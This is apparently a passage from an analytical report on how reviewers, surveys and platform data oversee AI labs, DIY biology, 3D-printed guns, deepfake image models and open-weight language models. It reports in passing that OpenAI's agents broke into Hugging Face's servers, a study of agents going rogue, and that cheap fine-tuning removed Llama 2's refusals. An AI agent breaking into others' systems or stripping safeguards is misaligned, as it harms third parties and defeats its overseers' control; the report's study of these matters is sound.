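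The lighter review was therefore published in full, while the deeper one was published without much of its best evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions also suit a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material was hazardous. Readers have to trust METR, much as they have to trust INPO's confidential reports on nuclear plants.

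In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers with access still depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an internal investigation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) carried reports that some of the information they had allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation.

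Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

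OpenAI disputes this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a statement of 9 October in which the company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no details of what they had shared.

Both sides could be describing the same events. A company that lets in reviewers needs rules about what staff may tell them, and someone could break those rules with good intentions. Without the details, we can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished useful candour. Either way, an engineer who isn't sure what it is safe to tell METR will probably tell it less, and a reviewer can't easily detect what nobody mentions. Written rules on what staff may share, agreed with the reviewer in advance, would protect both the company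 and its employees.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades AI companies mainly from public documents. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent each company a survey to fill some of the gaps. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averages their grades and keeps individual grades confidential.

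The table gives the overall results and the grades for sharing information and for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The Future of Life Institute uses the American scale, where a B is worth 3, a C 2 and a D 1.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
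| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D− | F |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If all seven experts graded the company, one of them could have restored its C+ by marking it 0.14 higher, less than half the distance between adjacent grades. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much too large to explain this way.

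A review based on documents also rewards companies for writing things down. That is reasonable up to a point, since a company with no published safety plan may well have no plan. But the experts can't see whether staff follow a published plan. OpenAI received a C+ for risk assessment based on evidence up to early June, and in July its agents attacked Hugging Face.

It is hard to find a company that changed because of its grade. The best candidate is Meta, which failed the first edition in 2024 and has since risen to a D+ after publishing a more detailed safety framework, though the indicators and the panel have changed between editions. The institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and those deadlines, which carry penalties, seem a more likely cause than the grades. The panel attributes Z.ai's marks largely to Chinese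 regulation.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped some of their most important safety pledges, which were to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible marks for existential safety in December. All three got an F for it in July. The Index did at least make the retreat easy to see, because it had recorded what the companies said before.

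### Who pays the reviewers

Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the evaluator METR falls well short of independence. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It shares a building with some of their staff and has disclosed that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

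Some of this is unfair. A tester has to use the models to test them, and METR disclosed the social ties itself. Its reviews since then have also bluntly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But METR accepted the company's main conclusion in May, October and November, and those three agreements are almost no evidence of whether it is independent. An independent reviewer who endorsed nine out of ten sound assessments would endorse three in a row 73% of the time, while a captured reviewer would do so every time.

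Gyges is more convincing about staff and authority. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic's chief executive had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period would remove some of the pressure this puts on METR, and it would not require a new law.

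The Future of Life Institute doesn't need the companies' goodwill. Its largest gift came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin, and although Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, his company xAI still received an F. But low grades help the institute's advocacy. Early in 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and at least one member of its grading panel runs an organisation that lobbies for the same thing. Publishing each expert's marks would let readers check whether the campaigners grade more harshly than the academics, though some experts might then be less frank.

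### Whom they represent, and the charge of delay

Of all these reviewers, the Cambridge board had the best claim to speak for the people at risk. Its members lived near the laboratories, and their careers did not depend on the outcome. They were unelected, but an elected council voted on their advice. METR's staff and the Index's panellists are chosen for their expertise, and the public has no say in who they are.

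The Saami case is more difficult. The Saami Council could speak with authority about a flight over Saami land, and more than 35 Indigenous organisations signed a later letter against solar geoengineering. But the council opposed the technology everywhere, and people in very hot countries who might one day want it had no say either. *Dimming the midnight sun?* notes that Indigenous peoples are among those most vulnerable both to climate change and to any side effects of geoengineering, so even their interests are mixed. Supporters of the research can argue that a small experiment would have given everyone better evidence for deciding. The council would reply that research creates momentum towards use, and that people should object before it starts.

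Scientists often complain that review holds up useful work. In Cambridge the delay was real but limited, because the moratorium covered only the riskier experiments and ended with a decision. SCoPEx's advisers set a condition with no deadline, and the researchers never met it. Giving reviewers a deadline, with a short extension if they need one, would seem to address most of the complaint.

Reviews of AI models can hardly delay their release, because the models are already in use. METR, for example, published its assessment of Anthropic's July models in November, nearly four months after the date the assessment applied to.

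## Surveys and platform data on amateur and open-sharing communities

Reviewers can find a university or an AI company, but nobody has a list of the people who edit genes at home, print guns or download AI models. Most do so without an employer or a licence, so nobody can punish them by firing them or revoking a licence. Researchers have studied these communities by surveying their members and counting what people upload, download and request.

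### Do-it-yourself biology

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biologists work with DNA and microbes outside universities and companies, at home or in community laboratories. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes projects ranging from glowing beer to cheap insulin. A science writer with almost no experience in genetics used a $209 kit to make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic in a weekend, though bacteria with the same resistance are already common in American meat. Many DIY biologists are not really amateurs. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (Erikainen, 2022) cites surveys in which men and people with advanced degrees were overrepresented, and about a quarter of respondents were students.

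The FBI raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals. From 2009 it tried a friendlier approach, sending observers to community meetings, promoting safety training and sponsoring iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. Some community laboratories now keep agents informed of their events and experiments. This contact is useful because some scientists who knew about He Jiankui's edited embryos later said they had not known whom to tell.

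In 2011 DIY biologists in North America and Europe adopted codes of ethics. Each code's only instruction on safety was to "adopt safe practices". Community laboratories have more useful rules. Most allow only experiments that pose no significant risk to people or the environment, and a safety committee usually has to review a project before it starts. BioCurious, in California, also forbids members to inject people with anything or to take modified organisms out of the laboratory. In 2020 community leaders published a safety handbook of about 250 pages.

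Volunteers have found it harder to keep such efforts going. In 2013 they set up a service that answered hobbyists' safety questions, but it closed because liability insurance cost too much. DIYbio.org, the network behind it, had largely stopped operating by 2018.

The codes mainly don't reach people who work alone, because a community laboratory can only expel its own members. Some suppliers refuse to ship genetic material to home addresses, but Mehlman and colleagues cite accounts from experimenters that an invented company name gets around this. The codes don't cover unlicensed businesses either. In December 2022 a local inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an illegal laboratory with containers labelled as dangerous pathogens. In 2026 investigators found another illegal laboratory in a house in Las Vegas.

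### Amateur projects during the pandemic

The best evidence on how amateurs use safety rules comes from the first months of the covid pandemic. Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform for open science, let anyone propose a project against the virus, and thousands joined. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 1,300 pages of messages and other material and on interviews with 31 people. Some early participants wanted to collect samples, which could have brought the virus into their laboratories. JOGL's chief executive proposed a safety board on 11 March 2020, and by early April its ten members had published fifteen pages of guidelines. They worked this quickly because several of them had already drafted much of the community handbook.

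The board decided only to advise. Some members doubted that participants would accept its authority, and others worried that they would be liable if a project they approved hurt someone. Since insurance costs had also closed the earlier advice service, legal protection for volunteer reviewers might do more for safety in this field than another code.

Wexler and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had worked on projects. Nine knew about the guidelines, but none mentioned using them. Eight of those nine had received a grant of a few thousand dollars from JOGL, which required applicants to tick a box agreeing to follow the guidelines. The three who did not know about them had received no grant. The grants therefore seem to have made people aware of the guidelines without getting them to use them.

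This does not mean that participants were careless, because many projects involved software or stalled before safety became an issue, and experienced biologists led most of those that got further. But the interviews are also weak evidence that participants were careful. Even if 12 randomly chosen people had all been careful, up to 22% of the community could still have been careless. The 12 interviewees were not chosen at random, and a reckless person is less likely than most to give an hour-long interview about safety and ethics. Erikainen's own study of the websites of 88 DIY biology groups has a similar gap, because someone who avoids attention will not have a website with a mission statement.

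JOGL did turn away one project. In late 2020 a group called RaDVaC, which had published instructions for a homemade, self-administered covid vaccine, discussed joining. The board was no longer active, so there was no formal review, but JOGL's leaders turned the project down after an informal video call. Two people involved thought the guidelines had helped justify the refusal. The decision denied RaDVaC a larger audience, but the instructions were already on its website.

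### Codes, education and the iGEM review

Professional scientists have also shown little enthusiasm for formal codes. After the controversy over H5N1 bird flu, the Swiss Academy of Sciences set out to write a code on the misuse of biology and consulted 46 scientists, nearly all of them academics. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, report that most doubted whether a code would be useful. Many disliked the restrictive tone of existing codes and asked how anyone would enforce one. They preferred education and open discussion, so the academy published a brochure instead.

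Only one of the more than 30 institutes represented in the consultation had specific guidelines on responsible behaviour, whereas Switzerland's DIY biologists, some of whom joined the sessions, already had a code of ethics. The consultation is good evidence of which measures scientists will accept, but not of whether those measures work, since most participants thought misuse very unlikely and would naturally prefer a brochure to rules.

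iGEM has more influence over its participants because they want to compete. The 2021 competition had 350 projects and 7,314 participants, according to Moon (2022), in *iGEM 2021*. Its reviews have several layers, which Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*. iGEM's leaders and judges review each team's materials and planned experiments, a safety and security committee examines any concerns, and a commercial partner screens for hazards.

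In 2018 a student team modified a cockroach-killing fungus to help it evade the insects' immune defences. The students added a genetic kill switch to limit its spread, but did not address the risk that someone could use the same methods to make other pathogens more dangerous. iGEM regards the project as a near miss and introduced new rules on such projects in 2019.

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, tested how consistently reviewers judge these risks. They gave 18 experts and 49 students the details of four past iGEM projects, including one involving a cockroach fungus. Even among the experts, ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on the risk scale. On average, two experts assessing the same project agreed on only about 60% of the possible precautions.

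Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on using insects to spread protective viruses among crops would have stopped it. If a quarter of all experts would do the same, a random panel of five would have a 24% chance (0.75^5) of including none of them. The cockroach project received the lowest average risk rating of the four projects, and no expert wanted to stop it. iGEM had considered it a near miss, so either iGEM worried too much or the experts overlooked what had worried it.

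Real committees probably agree more than these reviewers did, because members can talk to each other and question the researchers. Greene and colleagues also chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. One of their results is weak evidence against relying on education. Students rated each project before and after working through detailed questions about its risks, and on average their ratings did not change. A course might work better, since it covers much more than a questionnaire.

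### Present risk and growing capability

Mehlman and colleagues think that self-regulation is adequate for now. They know of no dangerous lapses in community laboratories and no serious harm from publicized self-experiments, and they think work with dangerous pathogens requires more skill than most people working in home laboratories have. Stricter rules might also lead experimenters to hide their work. Yet they acknowledge that no similar hobby relies entirely on self-regulation. In amateur radio, for example, volunteers write and run the licensing exams, but a federal agency oversees the system.

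Trump and colleagues are more worried about the future. Genetic engineering keeps getting cheaper, faster and easier, which in their view makes security depend on a nearly unlimited number of unsupervised people. AI models have since strengthened this argument, because beginners can use them to answer many practical questions that once required a trained colleague. Some critics go further and expect malicious DIY biologists to appear eventually.

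Much of this disagreement is about timing. Mehlman and colleagues would consider outside regulation if serious lapses occurred. That plan is sensible for burns, infections and small spills, which would give regulators time to react, but the first serious lapse with a contagious pathogen could be catastrophic. Their case is strong for community laboratories, where other people can see what a member is doing, but much weaker for people working alone, because a lack of reported accidents among them is very little evidence of safety.

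### 3D-printed guns

Unlike most DIY biologists, some gun designers aim to spread weapons. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the group to remove the files while it considered whether publishing them broke arms-export rules. The group complied, but other people had already copied the files to sharing sites such as the Pirate Bay.

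Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015, arguing that its gun files were protected speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let it publish them, but several states objected and a federal judge blocked the plan. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in 2020, anyone who wants to post ready-to-print gun files openly online needs a licence.

Meanwhile, the designs improved. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun released in 2020, contains no parts that the law regulates as gun parts, and police have found examples in more than a dozen countries. The Australian state of New South Wales made it a crime in 2015 to possess gun design files without authorisation, and in 2026 California sued websites that distribute them. These measures can lead to penalties for people within a court's jurisdiction and make the files harder for casual users to find, but they cannot remove copies already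 in circulation.

Downloads are a poor guide to how many people have made or fired a gun, because many people download the files out of curiosity. Hardly any known crimes involved a Liberator. Police recoveries are a better measure, but they combine guns from different sources. In California, recoveries of guns without serial numbers rose from 26 in 2015 to about 11,000 in 2021, though most were made from kits of parts, not printed. Kit sellers can be located, so the federal government was able to require serial numbers and background checks for kits in 2022. Someone with a printed gun still needs ammunition, which many countries control strictly. Physical supplies such as ammunition and ordered DNA are easier to control than information.

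### AI models of real people

Image models are much better documented, because the sites that share them publish download counts. The models have legitimate uses in art, design and advertising, but people also use them to make sexual images of others without consent. A user can adapt a general image model to depict a particular person by training a small add-on file, called a LoRA. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), this takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

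By the end of 2024, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had 34,439 models tagged "celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. The count covers all models of identifiable people, not only those intended for sexual images. About 15% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but uploaders had reason to avoid such tags because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. In a closer study of about 2,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

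A few people did much of the uploading. About 2,800 users had posted the celebrity models, and one of them had posted 975. Tips for these models totalled only about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model, so they can't have motivated many uploaders.

Civitai's rules had a large gap. The site banned sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample images weren't sexual. It enforced some other rules better. It also banned realistic images of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for making them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

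Civitai let users offer small rewards for models or images, and in August 2024 it banned requests for depictions of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests made between October 2023 and January 2025. It found 323 for real people, mostly women, and such requests continued after the ban. Civitai also had a notice telling users to keep pictures of real people decent, but it appeared on only 58% of the sexually explicit requests for real people, compared with 86% of the others.

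### What payment firms and the law changed

Payment companies had more effect on Civitai than the site's own rules. Under pressure from them, Civitai stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor cut it off anyway in May 2025, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted models of celebrities too, but it restricted pornography in general at the same time. Payment companies can force a change within weeks, but they are not accountable to anyone for which content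 they choose to restrict.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The uploaders gave them generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up what each one was. The reporter found no express ban on models of real people in Hugging Face's content policy, although Hawkins and colleagues had earlier quoted a rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents.

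If those 5,000 were the only copies, the ban removed about 90% of the models from easy reach, far more than the removal of the Liberator files achieved. The true figure is probably lower, because people keep private copies and are most likely to save the most popular models. Still, partial removal is more useful here than it would be for a pathogen, because preventing each abusive image spares someone harm.

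Models of particular people matter less now that image-editing models can undress someone in a single photograph, with no add-on file. Hugging Face hosts user-built web pages, called Spaces, where visitors can run such models without installing anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026), an audit of Spaces for the research group AI Forensics, found that only 3% of the image and video Spaces checked had code to screen the results, and none screened the requests. Seven of the nine leading editing models complied with a simple request to undress an artificial person.

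Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up image-editing pages that recorded visitors' requests but returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. About 7% of the sexual requests concerned a child. Bouchaud and Semenzin call their overall figure a lower bound because they had not advertised the pages for sexual use. That may be too confident, because people may be more likely to try an unfamiliar page after better-known tools have refused their requests. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

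Two days after *WIRED* reported on the problem, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it reviewed such tools before they went public. American law mainly targets the images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union has gone further by targeting the tools. In June 2026 its parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make such images or lacking reasonable safeguards against them. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December if member governments formally adopted it.

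None of the platform studies measures harm. One person may download a model and never use it, while another makes thousands of images and sends them to the victim's employer. Counts of shared models also miss most private victims, because a model of an unknown woman interests few people except those who know her. Celebrities dominated Civitai's most popular models, but recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests to Bouchaud and Semenzin's pages. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, likewise found that abuse had spread to ordinary people. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes users who share tools and advice across several platforms, so a study of any one site covers only part of the activity.

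Surveys of potential victims measure harm more directly. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. But such surveys can't show which tool made the image, so they can't show whether any particular site's rules helped.

### Open-weight language models

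Large companies release many open-weight language models, under two broad kinds of licence. Permissive licences allow almost any use. DeepSeek released its R1 model under one in January 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under one that August. Other licences, such as Meta's for its Llama models, forbid some uses, including weapons development. A company with lawyers will probably obey such a licence, but to enforce it, the developer has to discover a breach and find someone over whom a court has jurisdiction. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said this was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

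Sharing sites could also limit access to dangerous models. Hugging Face can remove a model or require users to request access. But it hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, and finding out what a language model can do takes far more work than reading its name. If the site missed thousands of image models with names like "Test model", it would probably miss a language model that someone had quietly retrained to help with weapons.

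Control over access can also fail before a public release. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it on 4chan. People who download a model can then remove its safety training. Later that year, researchers used LoRA fine-tuning to remove most of Llama 2's refusals for less than $200. The developer can't see what people ask a downloaded model or ban those who misuse it.

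Some precautions still work after a model has been downloaded, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that a small model trained this way resisted long retraining on dangerous biology, though it could still use information that a user gave it. A developer can also test the worst case before release. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse, and released the ordinary version after judging that even the altered one fell below its threshold for high risk. But nothing obliges every other developer to be as careful, and one careless release can undo everyone else's restraint, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

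Openness also helps defenders, as it did when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, and it can help researchers in the same way. The commercial models that Ghosh and colleagues used would not process highly explicit pictures, so the researchers had to classify those requests from the text alone. Bouchaud and Semenzin sorted the requests they had collected with Google's open-weight Gemma 4, so their staff did not have to read most of them.

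An independent researcher can study an open-weight model's internal workings, keep sensitive data on a private computer and repeat a test on the same model years later. The developer can't respond to an embarrassing result by withdrawing access, which Anthropic could do to METR. Models that are already public provide many of these benefits, so delaying the release of a more capable one would harm researchers less than banning open models would. The delay would harm defenders more than researchers, because defenders may need a model as good as the attacker's.
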